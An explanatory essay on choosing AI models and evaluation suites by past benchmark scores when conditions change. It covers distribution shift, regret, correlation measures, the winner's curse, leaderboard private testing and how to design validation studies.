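# Choosing AI models and evaluation suites by their past scores when conditions change

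## Screening by past scores: the basic terms

Screening by past scores means choosing an AI model by its past results on a test, instead of trying every available model on the job itself. Few people who use machine learning can avoid it. Hugging Face, an online library of trained models, offers more than 1.9 million for download (Kay, Van Horn and colleagues, 2025, *Consensus-Driven Active Model Selection*). An ecologist with a year of animal photographs to sort might look up published scores and take a model near the top. This often works well, but it goes wrong when the test and the job differ in a way that matters, and it is hard to know beforehand which differences those are.

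### Screen, target and regret

A *screen* is a rule that keeps or picks candidates by their score on an earlier or cheaper test. "Take the model with the highest accuracy on last year's photographs" and "reject anything below 85%" are both screens. The score the rule uses is the *proxy score*. The *target* is the result the chooser cares about, in the setting where the model will work. The *candidate pool* is the set of models to choose from.

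*Regret* is the price of a bad pick. Write S(m) for the proxy score of model m and T(m) for its target result. The screen takes the model with the highest S, and

regret = (highest T in the pool) − (T of the model taken).

Kay and colleagues calculated how far the chosen model falls short of the best available one on several image and text tasks. For one task, they took 48 saved versions of wildlife classifiers and picked the one with the best accuracy on new photographs of the same kind as the training data. On photographs from other cameras, that pick was 9.8 percentage points less accurate than the best of the 48. The same rule led to a gap of 0.8 points on satellite images and 0.1 on product reviews. An ordinary screen can therefore lose almost no accuracy or quite a lot, and the rule alone doesn't show which to expect.

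Regret has two limits. Calculating it requires every candidate's target result, which someone choosing in practice does not have. It also compares candidates only with one another, so the best model in a pool has zero regret even if every model in the pool is useless for the job.

An *evaluation suite* is a set of tests that people use together to judge models. The *harness* is the software, prompts, tools and limits used to test a model, and it can matter as much as the model does. For example, ARC-AGI-3 is a test made of small turn-based games whose rules the player has to work out. OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra scored at best 62.7% on it in a plain harness, where only the model's own notes carry over from turn to turn. It scored 99.9% in a harness that also preserves its hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.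 News reports compared the 99.9% with 7.8% for an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* pointed out that the 7.8% came from the plain harness, and admitted that TNW's own launch story had made the same comparison. With both models in the plain harness, the scores are 62.7% and 7.8%, so Astra is still far ahead, but by about 55 points instead of 92. Anyone choosing a model will use it in a particular harness, and a score from somebody else's harness describes a slightly different candidate.

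### Order against level

People use screens to pick the best model or to apply a pass mark. Picking the best model requires a screen that ranks the models correctly, or at least puts the best one first. Applying a pass mark requires a screen that accurately estimates each model's level of performance.

Suppose three models score 91%, 87% and 82% on a test, and conditions of use lower every score by 12 points, to 79%, 75% and 70%. The ranking is unchanged, so a buyer who chose the top scorer still has the best of the three, with zero regret. But a hospital with a pass mark of 80% would have approved all three models on their test scores, and all three now fall short of it.

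Real shifts are never so even, but in image recognition they have often come close. ImageNet is the collection of labelled photographs on which image classifiers competed through the 2010s. *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, recounts that models that did better on ImageNet generally did better on other datasets too, although the accuracy figures did not carry over even between similar datasets. Researchers even built ImageNot, a dataset of noisy web material that matched ImageNet in size but was otherwise as different as they could make it. When they trained the main model designs of the ImageNet years on it from scratch, the designs ranked in the same order as on ImageNet.

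A model's level of accuracy can differ greatly from one site to another. Jeon, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons and Open Questions from a Unified Study of Camera-Trap Species Recognition*, ran one model, BioCLIP 2, at 546 camera traps (fixed cameras that photograph passing animals) without any training for the particular site. Its accuracy was above 90% at 161 cameras and between 50% and 80% at another 162. If an ecologist installed the model everywhere after it passed a test at one of the good sites, that pass would be weak evidence of its accuracy at the others.

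Rankings can also change with conditions. The wildlife screen with a regret of 9.8 points ranked the best model too low. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2025) report in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* that existing language model tests give contradictory rankings, even when they aim at similar skills. And when a suite merges many tasks into one ranking, adding a few weak models to the comparison can change the order of the leaders, according to the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems essay. Rankings were stable for the tests and models of the ImageNet years, but anyone using other tests or models has to check whether the same holds.

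### Three kinds of distribution shift

*Distribution shift* is a difference between the data or conditions of the test and those of use. Researchers usually describe it relative to the training data. *In-distribution* (ID) data come from the same source as the training data, and *out-of-distribution* (OOD) data come from a different source or time. To measure ID accuracy, researchers test the model on examples held out from the training source. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) found in *Accuracy on the Line* that on many datasets, ID and OOD accuracy rise together along a nearly straight line once suitably rescaled. The distinction between ID and OOD is less clear for large language models because outsiders seldom know what the training data contained. Someone choosing a model still has to ask how the use differs from the test that produced the score.

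X is the input, such as a photograph or a patient's symptoms, and Y is the correct label, such as the species in the photograph or the patient's disease. The two can change in three standard ways.

| What changes | Usual name | What stays the same | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| The mix of inputs, P(X) | Covariate shift | The label for a given input, P(Y given X) | A camera takes more of its pictures at night, but a picture of a fox is still a picture of a fox. |
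| The frequency of the labels, P(Y) | Label shift, or prior probability shift | What each label looks like, P(X given Y) | In winter more patients have flu, with the same symptoms as ever. |
| The relation between input and label, P(Y given X) | Concept shift | Often the inputs themselves | A bank changes its loan policy, and applicants it used to count as good risks now count as bad. |

The remedy depends on what has changed. If only the mix of inputs has changed, the old test results are still valid but need new weights. If only the label frequencies have changed and the new ones are known, Bayes' theorem gives a correction to the model's predicted probabilities, as *Shift Happens* (2021) explains. Concept shift is the hardest case because the old test labels are wrong. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) points out that no method can be robust to arbitrary changes in how labels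 depend on inputs.

Under the assumptions of *Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation* (2023), data alone cannot distinguish covariate shift from label shift. Telling them apart also requires knowing something about how the data arise, for instance that diseases cause symptoms and not the other way round.

Real shifts also come mixed. Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, describe a model that predicts from census data whether a person has a job. They trained it on West Virginia, where its accuracy was 70%, and in Maryland its accuracy was 61%. To account for the lost nine points they construct a shared population, weighted towards the sorts of people common in both states, and go from one state to the other by way of it:

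- From West Virginia's people to the shared population, keeping West Virginia's relation between traits and employment. A large loss here means that Maryland has more of the people who were hard to predict all along.
- From West Virginia's relation to Maryland's, keeping the shared population. A loss here means that similar people have different chances of a job in the two states.
- From the shared population to all of Maryland, keeping Maryland's relation. A loss here comes from kinds of people whom West Virginia rarely has.

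The three losses add up to the whole drop, and each has its own remedy. The modeller can reweight the old data, collect new labels (or more facts about each person), or survey the missing groups. Many shifts do no harm, but researchers tend to draw their examples from those that do. Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) deliberately left datasets out of *WILDS*, their collection of ten datasets with realistic shifts, if the shift had caused no appreciable drop.

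### An example with day and night

A change in the mix of inputs can ruin a screen, even though it sounds like the mildest of the three changes because each photograph keeps its correct label. In an invented example, wildlife classifier A is 95% accurate by day and 60% by night, while classifier B is 90% accurate by day and 80% by night. Day images make up 80% of the test set but only 30% of the images from the reserve where the chosen classifier will be used.

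| | Day | Night | Test (80% day) | Use (30% day) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier A | 95% | 60% | 88% | 70.5% |
| Classifier B | 90% | 80% | 88% | 83% |

The overall figures are weighted averages. On the test, A gets 0.8 × 95 + 0.2 × 60 = 88 and B gets 0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 80 = 88. In the reserve, A gets 0.3 × 95 + 0.7 × 60 = 70.5 and B gets 0.3 × 90 + 0.7 × 80 = 83. The models tie on the screen but differ by 12.5 points on the target. A chooser who flipped a coin to break the tie would have an expected regret of 6.25 points.

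If a share p of the images are day images, A leads B by 25p − 20 points. The models tied only because day images happened to make up exactly 80% of the test set. If they had made up 90%, A would have won by 91.5% to 89%, and the chooser would have taken the worse model with some confidence. A pass mark of 85% does no better here, since both models pass on the test set but fail in the reserve.

Koh and colleagues call this kind of change a subpopulation shift. They treat the data as a mixture of groups, each with its own fixed distribution, and only the groups' weights differ between training and test. Because those weights may be unknown when the model is used, they usually judge a model by its performance on its worst group. One satellite-image model in their collection was 55.3% accurate on the Americas and 32.8% on Africa, a difference that a single average would have hidden.

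In the invented case, the easy fix is to publish the day and night figures separately and let each user weight them. This works only if A stays 95% accurate by day and 60% by night at every site, which is doubtful. Vegetation, infrared lighting, camera placement and the local species can all change from one site to another (Paez Salamanca, 2026, *Is conservation AI ready?*). If different animals come out at night, the label frequencies also change between day and night.

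Anyone choosing a model has to measure its results on day and night images separately, because night is not always the harder group. *ShadowWolf* (2025), which tested software for finding wolves in camera-trap pictures, generally got better results on 334 night images than on 806 day images. It attributes this to the infrared lamp, which reaches only about 15 metres. In *An explainable deep vision system for animal classification and detection* (2020), the night-time classifier reached 98% and the daytime one 94%. The backgrounds in that study looked much the same from site to site after dark.

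### Correlation and criterion validity

With more than two or three models, people want a single number for how well the score tracks the target. *Correlation* is such a number, and it ranges from -1 to 1. If each model is plotted as a point by its score and its target result, correlation describes how close the points come to a straight line. At 1 they lie exactly on a rising line, at -1 they lie exactly on a falling line, and near 0 there is no straight-line trend.

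*Rank correlation* also runs from -1 to 1 but uses only the order of the scores. One common version counts pairs of models. Four models make six pairs, and if the test and the target rank five of them the same way and one the opposite way, the rank correlation is (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67.

Neither correlation is enough to settle every choice. In the example where every model lost 12 points, both correlations are exactly 1, although every model fell below the pass mark. The figure of 0.67 is the same whether the misplaced pair is at the bottom of the list, which doesn't matter to someone who wants the best model, or at the top, which leads them to pick the wrong one. Formulas that relate correlation to the expected gain from a screen need further assumptions about how the scores are spread.

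*Criterion validity* is the degree to which a score predicts a separately measured outcome. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) divides it into concurrent validity and predictive validity (whether the score predicts performance in real deployment). Criterion validity differs from a test's internal quality. As *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) notes about tests of common sense, a test may still predict nothing of interest after someone removes every ambiguous question and corrects every wrong answer.

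*Medical Large Language Model Benchmarks Should Prioritize Construct Validity* (2025) tested whether success on MedQA, a set of exam questions built around short descriptions of patients, predicts success on real cases. It estimated how often a language model is right about a real case, given that it was right about a similar MedQA question. That figure was barely above the model's overall accuracy on real cases, but it should have been well above it if the exam were a good guide. Accuracy was generally lower on real cases than on MedQA, and the two sets of scores correlated only modestly across models, so MedQA was also a doubtful guide to the models' order on real cases.

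### Choosing tests by their record

So far we have used a given test to choose among models, but the same terms apply to choosing tests from a pool to build an evaluation suite. The proxy score of a test is then how well it has ranked models in the past, and the target is how well it will rank the next ones. Regret and shift mean the same as before, with shift arising because next year's models may differ from those on which the test was judged.

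Few tests have been checked against an outside result, so two tests that rank models similarly may be equally wrong. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) tries to get around this by comparing the model rankings from each of 56 tests with those from all the tests said to measure the same thing, and with those from tests said to measure something else. In some cases, tests with a similar format, such as the same scoring method, agreed with one another more than tests of the same supposed ability did. A test can therefore build up a good record of agreement with others because they share a format, and selecting tests by that record may produce a suite that measures the format.

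## Working out what a screen can gain

Someone who knows roughly how well a score tracks the target can calculate, before choosing, how much better than average the top scorer should be on the target. This expected gain depends on the correlation between score and target, the number of candidates, and how much the candidates differ on the target. The same arithmetic explains why the top scorer tends to do worse on the target than its score suggests, and when it is worth measuring the target directly for a few finalists.

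### The expected gain from the top scorer

Express each candidate's score as a number of standard deviations above or below the pool's average, and do the same for its target result. (The standard deviation is the usual measure of spread. In a bell-shaped, or normal, distribution about two thirds of the values lie within one standard deviation of the average.) Suppose that score and target are *jointly normal*: both follow bell curves, and a plot of one against the other is an oval cloud around a straight line. If their correlation is ρ, a candidate with score s has

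expected target result = ρ × s.

The rest of its result is scatter, which averages zero at every score. Now take the top scorer of n candidates. Its score is, on average, the expected maximum of n standard normal draws, which mathematicians have tabulated. Call it k(n). It is 0.56 for 2 candidates, 1.16 for 5, 1.54 for 10, 1.87 for 20 and 2.51 for 100. So, with σ for the standard deviation of the target results across the pool,

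expected gain = ρ × k(n) × σ.

The gain is over the pool's average, which is also what a random pick would get. The best candidate on the target is itself k(n) × σ above average, so the expected regret is (1 − ρ) × k(n) × σ. For 20 candidates whose target accuracies have a standard deviation of 5 points:

| Correlation | Expected gain, in standard deviations | Expected gain, in points | Expected regret, in points |
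|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | +1.68 | +8.4 | 0.9 |
| 0.3 | +0.56 | +2.8 | 6.5 |
| −0.3 | −0.56 | −2.8 | 12.1 |

Choosing the candidate with the best past score beats a random pick on average, even when the correlation between past and later scores is only 0.3. If the correlation is −0.3, this method does worse than a random pick, and a larger pool makes the result worse still. Each extra candidate makes less difference than the one before, so going from 20 candidates to 100 raises the gain by only a third.

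Unless test scores and target results are perfectly correlated, the top scorer's expected target result is closer to the average than its score is. This is *regression to the mean*, and it happens even when nobody cheats. With a correlation of 0.9, a model 1.87 standard deviations above average on the test should be about 1.68 above average on the target. *Embedded Agency* (2019) lists this effect among the mechanisms behind Goodhart's law, the economist Charles Goodhart's observation that statistical regularities tend to collapse once people use them for control.

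The formula treats the candidates as independent draws from one distribution, but twenty lightly modified copies of one model offer less choice than twenty separate models. The formula also requires the correlation for this pool under the conditions of use, which takes some work to estimate and can differ from last year's figure.

### What heavy tails change

The bell-curve assumption matters most for extreme scores, because a screen selects the highest scorers. If errors have *heavy tails*, very large errors are much more common than under a bell curve, and an outstanding score may be due more to one such error than to the model's quality. For example, a model may score highly because it has memorised the test questions.

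Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, treat the score as the target result plus an independent error, and keep only the candidates above a cut-off. They prove that if the errors have light enough tails and the target has no ceiling, the expected target result grows without limit as the cut-off rises. If the errors have tails sufficiently heavier than the target's, the expected target result instead approaches the pool's average, so the gain from selection shrinks to zero.

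Selecting too strictly can do harm. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, analysed a target with a ceiling and errors that follow a power law (a particularly heavy-tailed distribution). As selection gets stricter, the expected target result first rises, then falls sharply towards the average. They therefore suggest that with a correlation of 0.9, keeping less than about the top half can be counter-productive.

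That is too pessimistic as a general rule. When El-Mhamdi and Hoang gave the target a power-law tail too, but a thinner one than the errors had, selection in their plotted example began to do harm only when it kept about one candidate in four million. When the target had the heavier tail, the score became an excellent guide to the target among the top scorers. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) drops the assumption that errors are independent of the target and finds that the way the two depend on each other also matters.

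El-Mhamdi and Hoang also simulated a choice among 100,000 settings of a recommendation algorithm. The test used to choose a setting underestimated how far past recommendations would shape the user's tastes. Test and target had a correlation of 0.8, so the normal formula would predict a gain of more than three standard deviations. The setting that scored highest on the test had a target result of 986, while the best available was 56,539.

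With a pool of 20, the practical danger is a single extreme score, so a candidate far ahead of the rest is worth rechecking before anyone applies the formula to it.

### The winner's curse

The disappointment described so far comes from the gap between score and target. The top scorer also tends to do worse on a repeat of the same kind of test. This effect, called the *winner's curse*, occurs because a test has a limited number of questions, so luck partly determines who comes first.

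Suppose 20 models each have a true accuracy of 80%, and each takes a 500-question test. The standard deviation of one model's score through luck alone is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 500), or about 1.8 percentage points. If the models' errors are independent, the highest of the 20 scores will on average be 1.87 × 1.8 = 3.3 points too high, so the top model will score about 83.3% despite being no better than the other 19.

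The overstatement is smaller when all the models answer the same 500 questions, because an easy set of questions raises all their scores together and doesn't affect which model comes first. If any two models' results on the same question have a correlation of 0.5, the typical chance difference between their scores is multiplied by √0.5, and the overstatement falls to about 2.4 points.

Usually the models do differ. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives the general formula for a fresh test set:

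expected overstatement = (1 − h²) × k(n) × (standard deviation of the measured scores),

where h² is the share of the variance in measured scores that reflects real differences. (Variance is the standard deviation squared.) Let the 20 models' true accuracies have a standard deviation of 3 points, with 1.8 points of independent luck on top. The measured scores then have a standard deviation of about 3.5 points, and h² is about 0.74. The winner appears 6.5 points above average, of which about 4.8 are real and 1.7 are luck. So the winner's curse is no reason to ignore the winner, who is still the best bet, but it is a reason to distrust the winning number.

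The curse also arises when a single change has to clear a pass mark. The same paper considers a proposed change that makes a model worse by an amount e, measured with noise whose standard deviation is also e. If a developer accepts the change only when it appears to help, the measurements that lead to acceptance overstate its effect by 1.53e on average. The accepted change therefore appears, on average, to improve the model by about half of e.

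A fresh test of the winner gives an unbiased estimate of its performance. Statistical corrections to the original score also help, but they can't determine which of two nearly tied models is better. In the simulations in *SOTA or Luck?* (2026), corrections made the winning score less inflated, but two models half a percentage point apart remained hard to rank.

Cawley and Talbot (2010), in *On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation*, measured the effect on 13 standard datasets when choosing among settings of one classifier. In the careless procedure, they used all the data to pick the settings, then repeatedly split the same data into training and test parts to estimate the error rate. In the careful procedure, they picked the settings afresh within each split, using only its training part. The careless procedure gave a lower error rate on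 all 13 datasets. The difference ranged from 0.02 to 1.19 percentage points, with the largest on breast cancer data, and was often about as large as the typical difference between competing algorithms.

A noisy screen can also reduce accuracy. Cawley and Talbot compared a simple classifier with a more flexible one that included the simple one as a special case, so with perfect tuning the flexible version could never do worse. On heart disease data, the flexible version had a better tuning score, but its error rate on new cases was 22.8%, against 16.7% for the simple version. It did significantly worse on most of the 13 datasets and significantly better on only one. Its many extra settings gave the tuning more ways to fit the quirks of a small sample. The gain formula doesn't account for this. It assumes that extra candidates are like the old ones, which implies that a larger pool always helps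 when the correlation is positive.

### Private attempts on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena is a website where people enter a prompt, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The site uses the votes to score each model. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found that some companies could test many private versions of a model there and release only the one they liked best. They identified 27 private Meta models on the main leaderboard between January and March 2025, before the release of Llama 4, and 43 including the leaderboard for models that handle images.

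To estimate the gain from private testing, the researchers simulated a company that privately tests 20 versions and keeps the best. Its top score was about 50 points higher than that of a company without private testing. A summary box in the paper still gives about 100 points for 10 versions. The researchers also entered two identical copies of one of their own models, which scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

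The site's operators disputed much of this. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objected that the simulation's result depends on an arbitrary choice of how much the versions vary. It put the effect of private testing at around 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and said that even this fades as new votes come in. It also correctly noted that the identical copies' margins of error overlapped. The margins were roughly 20 points either way, so a gap of 17 is ordinary noise. But a company that keeps the better of two noisy scores still benefits from that noise, as the experiment was meant to show.

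The two sides' estimates are closer than they seem. Singh and colleagues calculate that, with 3,000 votes, luck has a standard deviation of 6.3 points. The best of 50 identical versions would then score about 14 points too high, which is not far from LMArena's 11. Singh and colleagues give 17.7 because they use an approximation that overstates the expected maximum. The bigger numbers appear only when the versions really differ. If the true scores of 50 versions have a standard deviation of 20 points, the best measured score will be about 47 points above their average. By the formula for the winner's curse, about 43 of those points are real and about 4 are luck.

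Singh and colleagues count the whole rise as bias. For someone who wants to know how well the released model wins Arena votes, only the 4 points are bias, and fresh votes will remove them. For someone comparing two companies, the 43 points matter too, because a company allowed one attempt may rank below a rival whose typical model is weaker. A buyer who needs the model for a different job can expect only part of the 43 points to carry over, in proportion to the correlation between Arena votes and performance on that job.

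LMArena first replied publicly that it publishes a score only for the model a company releases. The blogger Simon Willison thought this missed the point. Publishing only that score doesn't remove the bias if the company picked the model for its score and the same votes still count. Before the dispute, LMArena listed such models after 2,000 votes, counted from the start of testing. It has since said that when more than 10 models were in private testing at once, it will mark a score as provisional until the model receives 2,000 new votes after release.

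### Why the correlation looks weaker among the leaders

A test may be useful to a buyer even if its scores barely predict performance in use among the ten models that score best on it. Comparing only models with similar scores weakens the correlation between score and performance, even when the underlying relation is unchanged. This effect is called *range restriction*.

Let u be the standard deviation of the scores within the selected group, divided by that in the whole pool. If score and target follow a straight line with equal scatter at every score, the correlation within the group is

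ρu / √(1 − ρ² + ρ²u²).

For the top tenth of a normal distribution, u is about 0.41. A correlation of 0.9 in the whole pool then falls to about 0.65 within the top tenth, and a correlation of 0.7 falls to about 0.37.

Both numbers are correct. The figure for the whole pool measures how well the test separates good models from bad ones, while the figure for the top tenth measures how much it helps in choosing among models that have already passed. El-Mhamdi and Hoang show that when errors are normally distributed, the correlation within the top group keeps falling towards zero as the group shrinks, although very slowly. The expected target result still rises as the selection narrows. A screen can therefore have succeeded in finding the leading models even if the correlation among them is weak.

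### Noise in the score and in the target

Measurement noise weakens correlations as well. The *reliability* of a measure is the share of its variance across candidates that reflects real differences, like h² above. If the noise in the two measures is independent,

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the score × reliability of the target measure).

Suppose the true correlation is 0.9, the test has a reliability of 0.8, and the target measure, perhaps a short trial with a few users, has a reliability of 0.5. The observed correlation will be about 0.57.

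The gain formula should use 0.9 × √0.8, or about 0.80, rather than 0.57. This figure includes noise in the test, which leads the chooser to worse models, but excludes noise in the trial, which affects only the estimate of how good the test is. With 20 candidates, it gives an expected gain of 1.5 standard deviations. Using 0.57 would understate the gain as 1.06 because the trial is a poor measure of the target.

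### Top scorer or shortlist

The chooser can use the score to draw up a shortlist, then measure the target on each finalist. On average, these measurements can add at most the expected regret of the top scorer. If even that much is worth less than the cost of a trial, the top scorer is the right choice.

A hypothetical firm wants a language model to draft replies to customers and has benchmark scores for 20 models. Its target is the share of drafts that staff can send unchanged. This share has a standard deviation of 5 percentage points across the models and correlates at 0.7 with the benchmark score. Trying out one model costs £3,000 in staff time, and each extra percentage point on the target is worth £10,000 over the life of the contract.

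The top scorer should be 0.7 × 1.87 × 5 = 6.5 points above average. For a shortlist of five, the calculation has two steps:

- The five highest scores average 1.21 standard deviations above the pool's mean, so the finalists' target results should average 0.7 × 1.21 = 0.85 above it.
- The finalists still differ on the target, with a standard deviation of about 0.80 of the pool's. The best of five draws is about 1.16 standard deviations above their average, which adds 0.93.

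The best finalist is therefore about 1.78 standard deviations, or 8.9 points, above the pool's average. The other rows follow from the same calculation, assuming a trial measures the target exactly.

| Models tried out | Expected gain, in points | Value | Cost of trials | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (take the top scorer) | 6.5 | £65,000 | £0 | £65,000 |
| Top 2 | 7.9 | £79,000 | £6,000 | £73,000 |
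| Top 3 | 8.5 | £85,000 | £9,000 | £76,000 |
| Top 5 | 8.9 | £89,000 | £15,000 | £74,000 |
| All 20 | 9.3 | £93,000 | £60,000 | £33,000 |

Three trials are the best value in the table, but two or five would do nearly as well, so the firm doesn't need to know the correlation exactly. Trying all 20 would gain less than half a point over trying five and would cost £45,000 more.

The correlation does matter when it is far from 0.7. At 0.9, picking the top scorer without a trial is worth £84,000, and trialling a shortlist of two is worth the same after costs, so the firm may as well skip the trials. At 0.3, picking the top scorer is worth only £28,000, while trialling a shortlist of five is worth about £59,000 after costs.

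Trying out a few finalists can be worthwhile even when the calculation favours neither option. A trial can expose a model whose score was an outlier, a possibility the normal formula leaves out. It also measures how well each finalist performs, which the firm needs to know if it has a pass mark. Trials are noisy, though, so the winner's trial result will also be somewhat too high, and a firm that needs an accurate figure should test the winner again on new letters.

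## Testing whether a score tracks the target

The gain formula requires a correlation between score and target, which the test's publisher often hasn't measured. For *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 papers that introduced language model benchmarks. Only 53.4% of the papers gave any evidence that the benchmark measured what it was meant to measure, and 31.2% compared it with a more realistic setting. 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing results. Anyone who wants the correlation for a particular job will usually have to run a *validation study*, measuring both score and target for a number of models and checking how well they agree.

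### Designing the study

Take the firm from the last section, which wants a model to draft replies to customers. Its study has five steps.

1. **Name the target.** "The share of drafts that staff send unchanged in an ordinary month" is something the firm can measure. "Helpfulness" is not, until someone says what counts as helpful. If the target has several parts, such as accuracy and tone, Bean and colleagues advise measuring each separately.
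2. **Sample models like those to be chosen among.** If the firm will choose among this year's mid-priced models, it should study those. Adding a few old, tiny models makes the test look better, because almost any test can tell them from the rest.
3. **Measure the target independently of the score.** Staff should not know which model wrote a draft or how it did on the benchmark. If a language model graded the benchmark, the same one should not grade the drafts, since its tastes would then push both numbers the same way.
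4. **Fix the analysis beforehand.** The firm writes down which statistic it will use and which models it will leave out, and why. With five benchmarks and four statistics it has twenty chances to find a flattering number, and the winner's curse applies to those too.
5. **Report the uncertainty.** A correlation from a dozen models can be far from the true one.

The target measure is often the weakest part of the test. In *Hy-MT3* (Tencent Hunyuan Team, 2026), ten professional annotators scored the same 651 translations from 0 to 100, and the standard deviation of the ten scores for each translation averaged 15.6 points. A firm that relies on one person's opinion of each draft will need many drafts, or several people rating each one, before it can usefully correlate a score with its target results.

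### Choosing the measure of agreement

The best test can be different under each of the usual statistics. Here are the target results of six invented models and their scores on three tests.

| Model | Target | Test A | Test B | Test C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 | 70 | 76 | 74 |
| 2 | 78 | 72 | 71 | 76 |
| 3 | 76 | 71 | 69 | 78 |
| 4 | 74 | 74 | 66 | 62 |
| 5 | 72 | 73 | 64 | 64 |
| 6 | 40 | 30 | 74 | 66 |

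*Pearson correlation* measures how closely two sets of scores follow a straight line, and *Spearman correlation* is the Pearson correlation of their ranks. *Kendall correlation* is the pair-counting rank correlation from the first section. *Pairwise accuracy* is the share of pairs that the test and the target rank the same way. Without ties, Kendall correlation is twice the pairwise accuracy minus 1, so both measures always rank tests in the same order.

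| | Test A | Test B | Test C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pearson | 0.97 | −0.25 | 0.42 |
| Spearman | −0.03 | 0.43 | 0.54 |
| Kendall | −0.07 | 0.47 | 0.20 |
| Pairwise accuracy | 47% | 73% | 60% |
| Regret, choosing from all six | 6 | 0 | 4 |
| Average regret, choosing between two | 2.4 | 9.3 | 5.1 |

Test A's Pearson correlation is 0.97 only because of model 6. Among the other five models it is −0.80. Test B ranks those five perfectly but puts the very weak model 6 second. Spearman correlation squares the differences in rank, so this one big mistake lowers B's score heavily, and test C, which makes only small mistakes, scores higher. Kendall correlation counts reversed pairs, and B scores higher because it has four to C's six.

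Regret depends on the choice the firm will face. The firm would pick the best model using test B if it could choose from all six, but test A gives the lowest average regret if it will be offered two at random. This is because using A never leads the firm to pick model 6. The firm should calculate regret for the kind of choice it expects to make, and average over many small pools drawn from its sample, since the regret from one pool depends on a single pick. A rank correlation is a useful second figure, and a plot of the points would have made the problem with model 6 obvious.

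### How much a few models can show

Ronald Fisher's method gives a margin of error for a Pearson correlation r measured on n models. It converts r to a quantity z whose errors are close to normal:

z = ½ ln((1 + r) / (1 − r)), with a standard error of about 1/√(n − 3).

The 95% interval for z extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of it, and the inverse formula, r = (e²ᶻ − 1)/(e²ᶻ + 1), converts the ends back into correlations. If a study finds a correlation of 0.6 over 23 models, z is 0.69 and its standard error is 1/√20, or 0.22. The interval for z is then 0.25 to 1.13, and the interval for the correlation is 0.25 to 0.81.

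Even a correlation of 0.8 over 10 models has a wide interval, from 0.34 to 0.95. In the earlier example of 20 candidates whose target results have a standard deviation of 5 points, the top scorer's expected gain could then be anywhere from 3.2 to 8.9 points. The study would need about 75 models to raise the lower end of the interval to 0.7.

They would also have to be 75 independent models, and AI models come in families. A developer typically releases several sizes of one design, trained on much the same data, so they tend to share strengths and faults. If one of them does better at drafting letters than its benchmark score suggests, its siblings probably do too. As a rough guide, the number of models a study is really worth is

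n / (1 + (m − 1) × a × b),

where m is the number of models per family, a is the correlation between siblings' scores, and b is the correlation between the amounts by which siblings' target results miss the overall line. For 23 models in six families, with a and b both 0.7, the answer is about 10. The correlation of 0.6 then has an interval of −0.05 to 0.89, so the test might be no use at all.

Resampling avoids assuming a bell curve. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, which had 23 models in six families, drew models at random from its own sample, allowing repeats, and recalculated the correlations each time. The spread of the results gives the margin of error. But drawing models one at a time still treats models from the same family as independent. Drawing whole families is safer, though six families give only a crude estimate.

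The paper also held out model families, which is closer to a buyer's problem when an unfamiliar company releases a model. It fitted a formula for predicting the target on five families and used it to predict the results of the sixth, holding out each family in turn. Knowing that one company's models are good does not help in this test. In some cases the predictions were worse than always guessing the average, and commonsense scores consistently improved them for only a few of the eight tasks.

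### What the score adds

A test can correlate well with the target because both go up with model size, which is often published. *Incremental validity* is the degree to which a score improves predictions that already use other known facts, such as size, release date and general ability. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that when researchers reduce many benchmark scores to a few underlying abilities, the abilities they extract are often proxies for size.

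The usual check is a *partial correlation*. The analyst predicts both the score and the target from size, then correlates what is left over. With one control, the formula is

partial correlation = (r_ST − r_SZ × r_TZ) / √((1 − r_SZ²)(1 − r_TZ²)),

where S is the score, T the target and Z the (logarithm of) size. Suppose score and target correlate at 0.8, and each correlates with size at 0.85. The partial correlation is 0.0775/0.2775, or about 0.28. Size alone would be a slightly better screen than the test. Using both raises the correlation with the target from 0.85 to 0.86, which in the example of 20 candidates is worth about a tenth of a percentage point.

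The test's 0.8 is still correct for someone choosing among models of all sizes without knowing the sizes. If they can only run models of one size, they need the 0.28, because the candidates no longer differ in size.

Each control variable reduces precision about as much as removing one model from the study. Controlling for six model families takes five control variables, before adding size or anything else. In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, no partial correlation was statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. With 23 models, this is weak evidence that the scores add nothing beyond the controls.

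### Models that failed the screen

A firm that has used a screen for some time has target results only for the models that passed. Statisticians call this the *selective labels* problem. One result is range restriction, which makes the correlation between score and target look weaker than it is across all candidates. More fundamentally, the firm can't tell how many good models it has rejected.

Sometimes staff have also admitted a few low-scoring models because they liked the demonstrations. The low scorers in use then all had impressive demonstrations, while the high scorers' demonstrations varied in quality. If a good demonstration is also a sign of good drafting, benchmark scores can appear unrelated or even negatively related to drafting quality among the admitted models, though higher scores go with better drafting across the whole pool. The usual correction for range restriction doesn't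 fix this, since it assumes that the score alone decided which models were admitted.

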